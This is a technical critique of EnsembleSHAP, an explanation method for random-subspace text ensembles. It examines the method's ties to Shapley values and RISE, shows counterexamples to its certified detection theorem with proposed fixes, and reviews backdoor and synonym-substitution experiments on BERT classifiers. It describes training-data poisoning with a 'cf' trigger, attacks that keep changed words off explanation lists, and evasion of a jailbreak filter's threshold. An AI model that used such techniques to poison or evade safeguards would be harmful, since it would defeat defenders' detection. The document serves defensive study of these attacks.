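Proving detection also requires a lower limit on the scores of the changed words, high enough to rank them above unchanged words whose scores may also have risen. Wang and Jia's theorem compares two such limits, but for the vote-based score instead of the Shapley value.

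## Can the ensemble's own votes explain its prediction?

To make its prediction, the ensemble labels N random groups of the input's features. Wang and Jia's method, EnsembleSHAP, computes importance scores from these labels alone. It needs no new queries, and the extra arithmetic took at most 0.03 seconds per text in their tests. It also never uses partial groups, so nobody can manipulate it by changing how the base model labels them.

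### Sharing out each vote

If a group votes for the predicted label, each of its k features gets 1/k of that vote. If it votes for another label, its features get nothing. A feature's vote-based score is the average of what it gets over all groups:

αᵢ = (1/k) × P(a group contains i and votes for the label)

Each feature is in a fraction k/d of the groups, so the score can also be written as

αᵢ = (1/d) × P(a group votes for the label, given that it contains i)

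The second form is easier to interpret. Every feature has the same d, so the ranking depends only on how often the classifiers predict the label from groups that contain each feature.

Suppose an input has four features and each group contains two of them. Of the six possible groups, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3} vote for the label, while {2,4} and {3,4} do not, so the label wins with a vote share of 0.667. All three groups containing feature 1 vote for the label, so it scores 0.250. Features 2 and 3 each have two votes out of three and score 0.167. Feature 4 has one out of three and scores 0.083.

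The score always lies between 0 and 1/d. In a 20-word text, no word can score more than 0.05. If the ensemble is unanimous, every word gets the maximum score, so the ranking contains no information.

### Correcting for uneven draws

An ensemble that draws only N groups has to estimate the scores. The obvious estimate follows the first formula and divides the number of groups that contain the feature and vote for the label by k × N. But some features appear in more groups than others by chance, which raises their scores. With 200 groups of four words from a 20-word text, each word appears in 40 groups on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the ensemble is unanimous, each word should get 0.05, but a word that appears 46 times gets 46/800, or 0.058, and one that appears 34 times gets 0.043.

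Wang and Jia therefore follow the second formula. They divide a feature's votes by the number of groups that contained it, and then by d. In the unanimous example, every word now gets exactly 0.05.

The correction helps most when the label wins nearly all of a word's groups. If the label's true share of those groups is 90%, the uncorrected estimate from the same 200 groups has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the corrected estimate. If the true share is 10%, the two estimates are almost equally precise.

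Wang and Jia tested the correction on texts that an attacker had altered, with 200 groups per text. They deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and checked whether the ensemble's label changed. The correction raised the proportion of changed labels from 82% to 87% on SST-2, from 92% to 96% on AG News, and from 95% to 99% on IMDb, a set of longer film reviews. One small drawback is that the corrected estimates add up only approximately to the observed vote share, while the obvious estimates always add up to it exactly.

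### An older method with nearly the same formula

RISE, one of the more robust image explainers discussed earlier, scores features in much the same way. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) define a pixel's importance as the model's expected output over random masks that keep the pixel. In one of their examples, an image network detects both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep. The importance map for "cow" shows that the network mistook a black sheep for a cow.

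Apart from the factor 1/d, which does not affect the ranking, RISE's definition is the second formula for the vote-based score. The methods differ in other ways:

- RISE averages the model's confidence, while EnsembleSHAP counts labels.
- RISE's masks don't keep a fixed number of pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues keep or drop each cell of a coarse grid at random, enlarge the grid to the size of the image with smooth edges, and shift it by a random amount. They do this because masking single pixels independently can make the model's output erratic and would require many more samples.
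- RISE divides by the expected number of times that a mask keeps a pixel, not the actual number, so it does not correct for uneven draws.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses RISE, with 4,000 masks per image, as a control for explainers that use a network's internal workings. Its formula leaves out the division. If every pixel has the same chance of being kept, the omission does not change the exact ranking, but the estimates still contain the error from uneven draws.

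More importantly, RISE masks parts of the image only to explain a model that normally sees the whole image. The model may respond strangely to these artificial inputs, which is the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited in LIME and SHAP. An ensemble's groups, however, are the inputs that determine its label. If the base model responds strangely to a group, this affects the vote as well, and the explanation should reflect it.

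Wang and Jia list RISE among the existing methods that require too much computation for ensembles and have no guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks. This is a fair description if RISE treats the ensemble as a black box and runs a new vote for every mask. But RISE ranks features exactly as EnsembleSHAP does if it is applied to the base model with masks that keep exactly k features and uses labels instead of confidences. This version can also reuse the existing votes, and any detection guarantee for the vote-based score applies to it too. Wang and Jia mainly add the link to random subspace classifiers, the correction for uneven draws and the proofs.

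*Explaining by Removing* (2020) connects RISE to game theory. It describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which output they examine and how they summarise the results. RISE's summary is closely related to the Banzhaf value, developed to measure voting power. A feature's Banzhaf value is the average output over the subsets that contain it minus the average over those that do not, and RISE uses only the first average.

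Leaving out the second average doesn't affect the ranking. If a mask keeps each feature independently with probability 1/2, the overall average output is halfway between the two averages, so a feature's Banzhaf value is twice the difference between its RISE score and the overall average. The overall average is the same for every feature. But if it isn't subtracted, a feature that the model ignores scores the overall average instead of zero. The vote-based score has a similar problem.

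### Which Shapley properties survive

Wang and Jia compare their score with a Shapley value based on the redrawn value function. This function uses only full groups, and when fewer than k features are present, it sets the vote share to 1/C, where C is the number of labels.

The vote-based score keeps local accuracy, meaning the scores add up to the label's vote share. A group that votes for the label gives 1/k to each of its k features, or 1 in total, and any other group gives nothing. The average total over all groups is therefore the vote share. In the example with pairs, 0.250 + 0.167 + 0.167 + 0.083 = 0.667. The Shapley scores have a smaller total because, under the efficiency property, they add up to the vote share minus the output with no features present. With two labels, that total is 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167.

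It also satisfies symmetry. Suppose features i and j make the same difference to every set of other features. Adding either one to the set of all features except i and j then gives the same vote share, so removing i leaves the same vote share as removing j. When the ensemble redraws without i, it uses exactly the groups that do not contain i. Among the groups that vote for the label, the same number therefore lack i as lack j. Equally many of them then contain i as contain j, so the two scores are equal.

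Wang and Jia leave out linearity because they find it hard to apply to subspace methods, but the score satisfies linearity in one natural sense. If two base models each labelled every group and their votes counted equally, each feature's score would be the average of its scores under the two models.

They also give up the dummy property, which assigns a score of zero to a feature that never makes a difference. For example, the earlier drug request contains four slang terms, "fictional", "not" and 14 other words that the base model ignores. Every word, including those 14, is in 969 of the 4,845 groups.

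| Word | Groups with the word that vote "harmful" | Vote-based score | Shapley value, redrawn | Shapley value, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one slang term | 833 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
| "not" | 514 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Any one ignored word | 456 | 0.024 | −0.024 | 0 |
| "fictional" | 62 | 0.003 | −0.199 | −0.052 |

Each ignored word gets a score of 0.024 because it shares the credit when it is in a group with a slang term. Together, the 14 ignored words get 62% of the total. The word "fictional" pushes the vote strongly towards "harmless", but its score for "harmful" is still slightly positive. An analyst can therefore use the order of the scores, but a positive score is not evidence that a word supports the label.

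Wang and Jia defend this by arguing that people often care more about which features matter most than about their exact scores, and that common tests of explanations depend only on the features' order. This is reasonable for an analyst who wants a short list of suspicious words, but would be less so for a bank customer who wants to know whether the model used their age at all.

The redrawn Shapley value also gives the ignored words nonzero scores. An ignored word takes one of the four places in a group and leaves less room for slang terms, so adding it to the text lowers the vote for "harmful". No feature can meet the dummy condition under this value function, even if the base model ignores it. If exactly k − 1 features are present, the vote share is set to 1/C. Adding any other feature makes one full group possible and changes the vote share to 0 or 1. Only the masked value function gives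 the ignored words a score of exactly zero.

### The same ranking as a Shapley value

Wang and Jia prove order consistency in place of the dummy and linearity properties: the vote-based score ranks one feature at least as high as another if and only if the redrawn Shapley value does. Their proof compares the total amount each feature adds to the vote share, separately for each number of features already present. The feature with the higher vote-based score has at least as large a total in every case. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these totals with positive weights, so it gives the same order.

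The equations in the proof also imply that the redrawn Shapley value is an increasing linear function of the vote-based score, so the two methods give the same order of features and the same relative sizes of the gaps between them.

To see why, consider a single group that votes for the label, and add the input's features in random order. The group contributes nothing until all k of its features are present. When the last of them arrives, the ensemble can draw the group, which raises the label's vote share. Every later feature makes more groups possible, which reduces this group's contribution. So the group's own features can only gain credit from it, and all other features can only lose credit. By symmetry, each of the group's features gains the same average amount a, and each of the others loses the same average amount b.

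Now suppose that V groups vote for the label and n of them contain feature i. The Shapley value of the feature is

φᵢ = a × n − b × (V − n) − 1/(C × d)

The last term comes from the convention for small sets. Adding the k-th feature replaces the assumed share of 1/C with an actual vote, and each feature has a 1/d chance of being k-th. Only n differs between features in the formula, and it is proportional to the vote-based score.

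For the example with pairs, a is 13/72 and b is 7/72. Feature 1 is in three of the four voting groups, so its Shapley value is 39/72 − 7/72 − 9/72 = 23/72, or 0.319. The other values follow in the same way:

| Feature | Voting groups that contain it | Vote-based score | Shapley value, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.083 | −0.236 |

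Each additional voting group adds 0.083 to the vote-based score and 0.278 to the Shapley value, so the ratio is always 10/3.

For any input with more than k features, working out a and b gives

φᵢ = (p − 1/C)/d + s × (αᵢ − p/d)

where p is the label's vote share and

s = [kd / (d − k)] × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(d − 1)]

The average vote-based score is p/d, and the average Shapley value is (p − 1/C)/d. The formula therefore multiplies the amount by which a feature's vote-based score is above or below average by s, then adds the result to the average Shapley value. With four features in pairs, s is 4 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 10/3. For a 20-word text with four words per group, s is about 8.57.

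The formula also shows that the arbitrary value of 1/C doesn't affect the order of the Shapley values here, because replacing it with another constant changes them all by the same amount. If the example with pairs used 0 instead of 0.5 for small sets, the scores would be 0.444, 0.167, 0.167 and −0.111, in the same order as before.

### How much the agreement is worth

Order consistency supports Wang and Jia's score less strongly than it may seem to, even though they describe Shapley values as long regarded as the gold standard for explanations. The agreement depends on the redrawn value function. For k or more features, every value of that function is an average of full-group votes, which the vote-based score also uses.

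A much simpler calculation gives the same ranking too. Delete one feature, let the ensemble redraw from the rest, and record how far the vote share falls. The fall is

[kd / (d − k)] × (αᵢ − p/d)

which is also a rising linear function of the score. In the example with pairs, deleting feature 1 lowers the vote share from 0.667 to 0.333, deleting feature 2 or 3 leaves it unchanged, and deleting feature 4 raises it to 1. For ranking features, the redrawn Shapley value therefore adds nothing to a test that deletes each feature once, although its definition involves every subset of the features. People usually prefer Shapley values to such tests because they account for how features work together in smaller sets, but this advantage disappears here.

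The masked value function does use information from smaller sets, and it can produce a different ranking. In the earlier example with the words u, v, a and b, the attacker had changed u, but the labels of partial groups gave v a Shapley value eight times as high as u's. The vote-based score doesn't use those labels, and it ranks u first, with 0.25 against 0.167 for each of the other words. In the larger example, the three changed words all had masked Shapley values of zero, but their vote-based scores are 0.05 each, compared with 0.021 for each of the 17 unchanged words.

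The right value function depends on what the analyst wants to know. Finding out how the base model combines the words within a group requires its labels for smaller sets of words. The votes themselves are better for finding out which words decided the vote, and someone who controls the base model cannot change them without also changing the ensemble's vote.

### What this means for the missing guarantee

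Because the rankings are identical, the exact redrawn Shapley value and the vote-based score give the same top-e list, as long as both break ties in the same way. Any proof that the changed features must appear in one list therefore applies to the other, as does any attack that keeps a word off the list. So it is too broad to say that Shapley values have no security guarantee for random subspace classifiers. If Wang and Jia's detection theorem holds for their score, it also holds for the Shapley value they define.

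An idealised version of LIME also ranks words by their vote-based scores. This version uses the redrawn vote shares of all possible variants, gives equal weight to variants with the same number of missing words, and fits every word instead of a selected few. Its coefficient for word i is higher than its coefficient for word j if replacing j with i raises the vote share on average. When the ensemble redraws, this replacement swaps groups that contain j for groups that contain i, so the vote share rises on average exactly when i has the higher vote-based score.

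The example with pairs confirms this. *Explaining by Removing* shows that a linear fit with equal weights for all subsets gives the Banzhaf values. For the four features, these values are 0.396, 0.063, 0.063 and −0.271. They again fall in equal steps as the number of voting groups decreases.

Analysts are likely to use Shapley and LIME explanations that query the base model, use the masked value function or rely on a small sample. The missing guarantee is still a problem for these explanations. In the drug request, for example, the explanation of the base model ranked "not" first, while the vote-based score ranks all four slang terms above it.

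The vote-based score is also an estimate when the ensemble draws only N groups, but it needs far fewer samples for the same accuracy. Suppose the ensemble has drawn 1,000 groups of four words from a 20-word text. An analyst can calculate the vote-based scores from the existing labels and convert them into redrawn Shapley values with the linear formula. The standard error of each Shapley value is at most about 0.014. Permutation sampling with 1,000 new queries can have a standard error of about 0.1, even if it uses a single group for every vote. An analyst who wants redrawn Shapley values therefore has no reason to run a separate Shapley explainer.

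## What does the detection guarantee prove, and where does it fail?

Theorem 1 in Wang and Jia's paper gives a certified detection size for the vote-based score. If an attacker changes the ensemble's label by changing at most T features, the certified detection size is a lower bound on how many of those features appear in the top-e list for the new, wrong label. The bound holds whichever features the attacker changes and whatever replaces them, and it covers both explanation-preserving and dual attacks.

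The idea behind the proof is good, but the proof miscounts some votes. Small examples show that the published theorem can certify a list that contains none of the changed words. A small correction restores the guarantee when there are two labels, but the problem is more serious with three or more, because a label can then win without gaining any votes.

### The condition

All the quantities in the theorem come from the clean input, before the attack. Let g be the gap between the original label's vote share and the new label's share. Let α stand for the vote-based scores for the new label. The theorem certifies r changed features if, for every label the attacker might bring about,

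[ g/(2k) − (r − 1)/d + L ] / (T − r + 1) ≥ α* + 1/d − C(d − 1 − T, k − 1) / [ k × C(d, k) ]

Here L is the sum of the T − r + 1 lowest scores, and α* is the (e − r + 1)-th highest score. The left side is meant to be a lower bound on the score of the highest-scoring changed feature missing from the list. The right side is an upper bound on the score of the lowest-scoring unchanged feature on the list.

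Wang and Jia give an alternative condition, and meeting either one is enough. The alternative treats all the listed unchanged features together. A group with a changed feature can contain at most k − 1 unchanged ones, so the total rise in the scores of unchanged features should be at most k − 1 times the total rise in the scores of changed features. The alternative mainly helps with long lists.

### Why the changed words should stand out

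Take the 20-word text with four words per group and vote shares of 0.9 for "harmful" and 0.1 for "harmless". The prediction certificate rules out a successful attack on one or two words, so let T be 3. If the votes for "harmless" are evenly spread, every word's score for that label is 0.1/20 = 0.005.

To certify two changed words, Wang and Jia argue by contradiction. Suppose the list contains at most one changed word. Then at least two changed words are missing, and every word on the list scores at least as high as they do. The proof tries to show that this is impossible:

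1. "Harmless" has to rise from 0.1 to more than 0.5. It needs new votes from at least 0.4 of all groups, which is half the gap.
2. Only groups with a changed word can switch. Each new vote gives a quarter of its credit to every word in the group, including at least one changed word. The changed words' scores therefore rise by at least 0.4/4 = 0.1 in total.
3. No word can score more than 1/d = 0.05, so the one changed word on the list accounts for at most 0.05 of the rise. The two missing words share the other 0.05, on top of the 0.005 that each had before. Their average is at least 0.03, so at least one of them scores 0.03 or more.
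4. An unchanged word can gain votes only through groups that it shares with a changed word. There are 409 such groups out of 4,845. Even if all of them switch to "harmless", the word's score rises by only 409/(4 × 4,845) = 0.0211, to 0.0261.

A missing changed word would then outrank every unchanged word on the list, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem therefore certifies two of the three changed words. It cannot certify all three, because two listed words could account for the entire rise of 0.1 and leave the missing word with a score of 0.005.

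For comparison, a random list of five words would contain at least two of the three changed words only 14% of the time. But a certified top-5 list may still contain three unchanged words, and the analyst can't tell from the theorem which ones they are. The alternative condition doesn't help, since it certifies two changed words only for lists of at least 13.

The proof depends on how the vote-based score divides credit. Every word in a group that votes for the new label gets an equal share of the credit for that vote, so a changed word can't add votes without getting credit for them. Masked Shapley values lack this property, as shown by the earlier example in which three changed words scored zero.

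Wang and Jia name four things that lead to a larger certified detection size, and the formula shows why:

- A large gap forces the attacker to win over more groups.
- If the new label's scores are even, the attacker has no especially low-scoring words to hide behind. Suppose instead that five of the 20 words each score 0.010 and the other 15 about 0.0033. The theorem then certifies only one changed word in a top-5 list.
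- When k/d is small, changed and unchanged words share fewer groups. In the extreme case of k = 1, each word votes alone, and a changed word that wins its vote goes from zero straight to the maximum score.
- With fewer changed words, each has to win over more groups.

### Votes that leave the new label

The error in the proof is in the step that converts votes into scores. An attack that gains votes for the new label can also lose some that the label already had. If a group whose vote is lost contains several changed words, each of those words loses credit, while the groups that replace it may contain only one changed word each. The changed words' total score can therefore rise by less than the net gain in votes would suggest.

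This can happen in a text of six words, u, v, w, x, y and z, with two words per group. Three of the 15 pairs (uv, wx and yz) vote "harmless", and the other 12 vote "harmful". When an attacker changes u and v, uv switches to "harmful", and the six pairs that join u or v to w, x or y switch to "harmless". "Harmless" now wins by 8 votes to 7.

Each vote contributes 1/30 to the score of each word in the pair. The changed words' total score rises from 2/30 to 6/30, an increase of 0.133. According to the proof, the increase must be at least g/(2k) = 0.6/4 = 0.15.

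This small shortfall is enough to break the guarantee. According to the theorem, at least one changed word scores 0.108 or more and no unchanged word scores above 0.1, so a changed word must rank first. In fact, the changed words u and v and the unchanged words w, x and y all score exactly 0.1. If the software breaks ties in favour of w, x and y, a top-3 list contains neither changed word.

A failure can occur without any ties, as in this example with a 14-word text. Before the attack, 28 of the 91 pairs of words vote "harmless", and each word is in four of those 28. The attacker changes four words, and all six pairs among them had voted "harmless". Each changed word is in three of those six pairs, and its fourth "harmless" vote came from a pair with an unchanged word, a different one for each changed word. The other six unchanged words were not in any "harmless" pair with a changed word.

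After the attack, the six pairs of changed words vote "harmful". To make up for them, the attacker gets a "harmless" vote from each of the 28 pairs that join a changed word to one of seven unchanged words, which are the six just mentioned and one other. No other pair of a changed and an unchanged word votes "harmless". Eighteen pairs of unchanged words still vote "harmless", so "harmless" wins by 46 to 45.

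Each changed word is now in seven winning pairs, but six unchanged words are each in eight. A top-6 list therefore contains no changed word, although both of the theorem's conditions certify that it contains at least one.

### A correction for two labels

The proof can avoid this problem by counting the votes after the attack instead of the change in scores. In the 20-word text, "harmless" must end up with more than half of the votes. Groups without a changed word vote as they did before, so they can supply at most 0.1 of the votes. So at least 0.4 of all groups must contain a changed word and vote "harmless" after the attack. The changed words' scores then add up to at least 0.1, whatever happened to the earlier votes.

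This argument drops the changed words' earlier scores from the formula. If all three changed words are missing from the list, their average score is at least 0.1/3 = 0.0333, which is above the unchanged words' limit of 0.0261. If one is on the list, it may account for 0.05 of the 0.1 total, and the average for the other two may then be only 0.025, which is below the limit. The corrected condition therefore certifies that at least one changed word is on the list, instead of at least two.

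But dropping all the earlier scores is more cautious than necessary. Before the attack, groups containing any single changed word and voting "harmless" already made up 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 of all groups. The groups without a changed word can therefore supply at most 0.08 of the votes, not 0.1. The groups with changed words must supply at least 0.42, so the changed words' scores add up to at least 0.105. With one changed word on the list, the other two average at least (0.105 − 0.05)/2 = 0.0275. This is above 0.0261, which restores the theorem's original result of two words. We can't count another 0.02 for each of the other changed words, because the same groups may contain all of them.

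| Treatment of the changed words' earlier scores | Minimum when certifying 1 word | When certifying 2 | When certifying 3 | Words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all of them (as published) | 0.0383 | 0.0300 | 0.0050 | 2 |
| Drop all of them | 0.0333 | 0.0250 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep one | 0.0350 | 0.0275 | 0.0050 | 2 |

The minimum in each column has to reach 0.0261. When scores are uneven, the general correction is to replace L with the T-th lowest score on the clean input, because any T changed features include at least one that scored at least that high. The corrected condition also holds if the attacker changes fewer than T features, because fewer features then share the same total.

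The proof is also too pessimistic because it counts a full 0.05 for a changed word on the list, as if no group contained two changed words. A direct count gives a stronger result for this text. Of the 4,845 groups, 2,465 contain a changed word, and 1,496 of those (0.309 of all groups) do not contain any one given changed word. The attack needs at least 0.42 of all groups, so at least 0.111 must come from groups that do contain that word. The word's score is then at least 0.111/4 = 0.0278, above the limit for unchanged words.

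The same is true of the other two changed words, so all three must outrank every unchanged word, and a top-3 list would contain exactly the words the attacker changed. For a confident two-label vote with evenly spread scores, the votes can therefore identify tampering even better than the theorem suggests.

### Winning without new votes

With three or more labels, the proof's first claim can be false. The new label can overtake the original one without gaining any votes if the attacker makes the original label lose votes to other labels.

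Suppose a text has ten words and the ensemble votes over all 45 pairs with six possible labels. All nine pairs that contain the word u vote for label A. The attacker changes u and scatters these nine votes over the last four labels:

| Label | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes before | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Votes after | 11 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

B now wins by 12 votes to 11. None of B's votes comes from a pair containing u, so u, the word that caused the error, has a score of zero for B. The same pairs vote for B as before the attack, so every word's score for B is unchanged.

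Suppose the 12 pairs for B include six of the other words three times each and the remaining three words twice each. The gap between A and B is 8/45, so the theorem requires u to score at least (8/45)/4 = 0.0444. The seventh-highest score for B is 0.0222, and changing one word can raise it to at most 0.0333, which is below 0.0444, so the theorem's condition holds for B. The condition also holds for the other four labels, so the theorem certifies that u is in the top seven, but u actually ranks last of the ten words.

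Three labels are enough if the text is a little longer. Suppose that a text has 14 words, that 43 of its 91 word pairs vote for A, 31 for B and 17 for C, and that all 13 pairs containing u vote for A. If changing u moves those 13 votes to C, then A and C have 30 votes each and B wins with 31. Again u scores zero. If ten of the other words are each in five pairs that vote for B, and the remaining three are each in four, the theorem certifies that u appears in a top-11 list.

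The redrawn Shapley value gives the same order, so it also ranks u last. A list of the words that support the winning label can't reveal a word whose only effect was to weaken a competitor. In the ten-word example, an analyst could identify u as the only word that never appears in a pair for A, but would have to know that A was the correct label or check the scores for every label that nearly won.

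A valid condition for any number of labels has to allow for this. Let Δ again be the share of groups that contain a changed feature. The original label can lose at most Δ, and the new label must make up the rest of the gap g. Groups that contain a changed feature and vote for the new label must therefore make up at least g − Δ of all groups. In the ten-word example, g is 8/45 and Δ is 9/45, so this bound is negative and there is no guarantee.

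For the 20-word text, g − Δ is 0.8 − 0.509 = 0.291. Dividing this by four and then among three words gives an average score of 0.0243, which is too low to certify even one changed word. Keeping one changed word's earlier votes helps in two ways. The 0.02 of groups that already voted for the new label contain a changed word, so fewer groups can switch to that label. These groups also didn't vote for the original label, so it has fewer votes to lose. The required share rises to 0.331 and the average to 0.0276, so the condition certifies one changed word.

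This affects Wang and Jia's certified results. SST-2 and IMDb have two labels, so only the overcount affects them. But AG News has four labels and the image data sets have 10 or 100, so their certified rates come from a condition that does not guarantee detection. Those rates may still be close to the truth, because an attacker has to arrange the votes quite carefully to win without gaining new ones. To find out, someone would have to recompute the rates with a valid condition.

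Wang and Jia do not discuss either error in their paper. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists the same work as *Intrinsic Explanation of Random Subspace Method for Enhanced Security Applications*. In the abstract there, they again claim that their guarantee is the first of its kind, and they mention no correction.

### Which text the certificate is for

Even a correct version of the theorem would be hard to use during an incident, because its condition requires the gap and the scores from the clean text, and the analyst has only the altered text. If the classifier labels the altered text "harmless" with 51% of the votes, it could have labelled the original "harmful" with 90% or with 60%.

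The difference matters because the guarantee depends heavily on the original vote. With two labels, evenly spread scores and three changed words, the corrected condition certifies that a changed word appears in a top-5 list only if the original label had at least 82% of the votes. Texts with closer votes are easier to attack, so the certificate is most likely to be missing for the texts an attacker would choose.

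Before any attack, the owner of an ensemble can still use the theorem to estimate how often the explanations would expose a successful attacker, by computing the certified detection size for a collection of clean texts. Wang and Jia use it this way. But an average over clean texts doesn't certify detection for the particular text an analyst is examining.

The analyst also has to assume a value of T. For the 20-word text, the published condition gives the following results, and so does the corrected one for two labels:

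| Assumed number of changed words (T) | Highest score an unchanged word can reach | Changed words certified in a top-5 list | Can such an attack change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0129 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 0.0199 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 0.0261 | 2 | Possibly |
| 4 | 0.0315 | 0 | Possibly |

The perfect results for one and two words mean very little. For T = 1, the formula requires the changed word to score at least 0.105, more than twice the maximum possible score. No word can score that high, because no one-word attack can succeed. The guarantee is true only because there is nothing to detect. Wang and Jia average the certified sizes over all their test texts, so a text like this one would count as full detection for T = 1 and T = 2.

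For this text, three is the only number of changed words for which an attack might work and the condition also certifies anything in a short list. If the attacker may have changed a fourth word, the certified number falls from two to zero. Four changed words might still be noticed, but the condition can't guarantee it.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a similar concern about certified robustness in general. They argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks. An analyst who hears that a method provably detects two of three changed words may reasonably, but wrongly, assume it does so for every suspicious text.

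### Sampling error before and after the attack

The theorem also needs exact vote shares and scores, which an ensemble can only estimate for longer texts. Wang and Jia use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which also give a confidence bound for the prediction certificate. They replace each quantity in the condition with whichever end of its interval makes certification harder. By default they draw 10,000 groups and set the confidence level at 99%.

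With 10,000 groups, each word of the 20-word text appears in about 2,000. If 10% of these vote "harmless", the interval for the true share runs from about 8% to 12.5%. It is this wide because the 1% chance of error is divided among the 20 words. The published condition still certifies two changed words, because 0.0280 exceeds 0.0273. The corrected condition gives 0.0260 instead of 0.0280, so it certifies only one. With 1,000 groups, the published condition also certifies only one.

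The paper's formula for the upper limit of its intervals mistakenly uses the lower limit's parameters. The difference is usually tiny, but the formula is undefined for a word that never appears in any group voting for the new label. If the word is absent from all 2,000 such groups, the standard upper limit would be about 0.4%.

Wang and Jia allow a 1% chance of error each for the lower limits of the scores, the upper limits and the vote shares. For two labels, this guarantees a combined confidence of only at least 97%. A defender could restore 99% confidence with slightly wider intervals.

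A larger gap is that these intervals cover only the clean text. The theorem covers the exact ranking after the attack, but the analyst sees a ranking estimated from a new sample of groups. Suppose a changed word has an exact score of 0.03 and an unchanged one has 0.0261. With 1,000 groups, the estimates would put these two in the wrong order about 6% of the time, and many other unchanged words may also outrank the changed one. The analyst can reduce this error by drawing more groups from the suspicious text, which is much easier than recovering the original text.

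### Inserted words and other voting rules

The theorem assumes that the attacker replaces words without changing the text's length. In Wang and Jia's backdoor tests, the attacker inserts the trigger "cf" three times, so a 20-word text grows to 23 words. If the ensemble masks 80% of the words, it then keeps about five per group instead of four.

Even if the ensemble kept four, the base model's input for a group without any trigger would change, because the masked triggers add three mask tokens and move the words after them to new positions. The base model may therefore give the group a different label, although the proof requires the label to stay the same. Like the prediction certificate, the theorem would still apply to a backdoor whose trigger replaces existing words, so the poisoned training data are not the obstacle.

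The theorem also does not apply directly to the jailbreak filter in Wang and Jia's tests, because the filter uses a threshold instead of a majority. It labels a prompt harmful if more than 10% of the prompt's altered copies get that label. If 30% of the copies are labeled "harmful" and 70% "harmless", the filter blocks the prompt, and an attacker has to switch another 20% of the copies to "harmless" to get it through. The theorem's gap would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, as if the attacker had already succeeded. A guarantee for this filter would have to be based on the number of votes needed to cross the 10% threshold.

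## What do the experiments show?

Wang and Jia compared the vote-based score with Shapley values and LIME on film reviews and news items, before and after attacks. On long reviews, the vote-based score identified the important words much more reliably. On shorter texts, it usually did slightly better than Shapley values and much better than LIME. But the comparison used Shapley and LIME explanations of the base model instead of the ensemble, and neither attack was designed to hide the changed words from an explainer. We therefore can't infer from these tests whether an attacker could manipulate Shapley or LIME explanations.

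### The classifiers and the attacks

The tests used 200 randomly chosen texts from each of the SST-2, IMDb and AG News data sets. For each data set, Wang and Jia trained BERT, a widely used language model, on masked texts for ten epochs and built a RanMASK ensemble around it. Each ensemble masked 80% of the words and drew 1,000 groups per text. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 79% on SST-2, 85.5% on IMDb and 91% on AG News.

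The first attack was a backdoor. Wang and Jia inserted ten trigger words into each of 10% of the training texts, so that at least one trigger would survive the masking. They inserted the trigger "cf" three times into each test text. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on IMDb, 96% on AG News and 100% on SST-2. Three triggers are only just enough to control the vote. If adding three triggers lengthens a text from 21 to 24 words and each group keeps five words, 52% of the groups contain at least one trigger.

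The second attack, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms until the label changes. It normally checks that the new sentence still resembles the old one, but Wang and Jia left out this check to make the attack succeed more often. It succeeded 92% of the time on SST-2, 87.5% on AG News and 56% on IMDb. On average, it replaced 2.47 words per text on SST-2, 10.98 on AG News and 14.31 on IMDb.

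### Deleting the most important words

One test deletes the 10% of words with the highest scores and checks whether the ensemble's label changes. If those words really determined the label, it should change often. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed:

| Attack | Data set | Vote-based score | Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SST-2 | 36.5 | 32.0 | 12.5 |
| None | IMDb | 60.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
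| None | AG News | 17.5 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Backdoor | SST-2 | 40.0 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| Backdoor | IMDb | 81.0 | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Backdoor | AG News | 73.5 | 72.5 | 20.5 |
| Synonyms | SST-2 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Synonyms | IMDb | 98.0 | 84.5 | 28.0 |
| Synonyms | AG News | 90.5 | 85.0 | 20.0 |

On unaltered IMDb reviews, the vote-based score changed twice as many labels as Shapley values and ten times as many as LIME. Its lead over Shapley values, 60 reviews out of 200, is far too large to be chance. Some other differences are tiny, such as its lead over Shapley values of two texts out of 200 on AG News items with a backdoor. Wang and Jia give no confidence intervals. They also don't report how often deleting random words changes the label, so we can't tell how much better LIME was than random deletion.

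The deletion test suits the vote-based score particularly well because the score ranks words by how far the ensemble's vote share falls when one word is deleted and the ensemble redraws. Deleting the top-ranked words therefore mostly checks that the score matches its definition, with reasonably small sampling error. This check is useful, but it is weak evidence that the score can find tampering.

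The result also depends on the ensemble. When Wang and Jia masked 90% of the words, deletion changed fewer labels because the vote depended less on any one word. The score still found the attacker's words about as well as before.

### Finding the attacker's words

An explanation is hard to grade when nobody knows which features the model used. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) address this problem by using backdoors, where the correct answer is known because the experimenter planted the trigger. Wang and Jia similarly treat the inserted triggers or replaced words as the correct answer. They measure recall, the proportion of these words that appear in the top-e list, only on texts where the attack succeeded.

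On IMDb reviews with a backdoor, a top-5 list had a recall of 0.892 for the vote-based score and 0.491 for Shapley values. For top-10 lists, recall was:

| Attack | Data set | Vote-based score | Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.498 |
| Backdoor | IMDb | 0.932 | 0.608 | 0.088 |
| Backdoor | AG News | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.276 |
| Synonyms | SST-2 | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.573 |
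| Synonyms | IMDb | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.061 |
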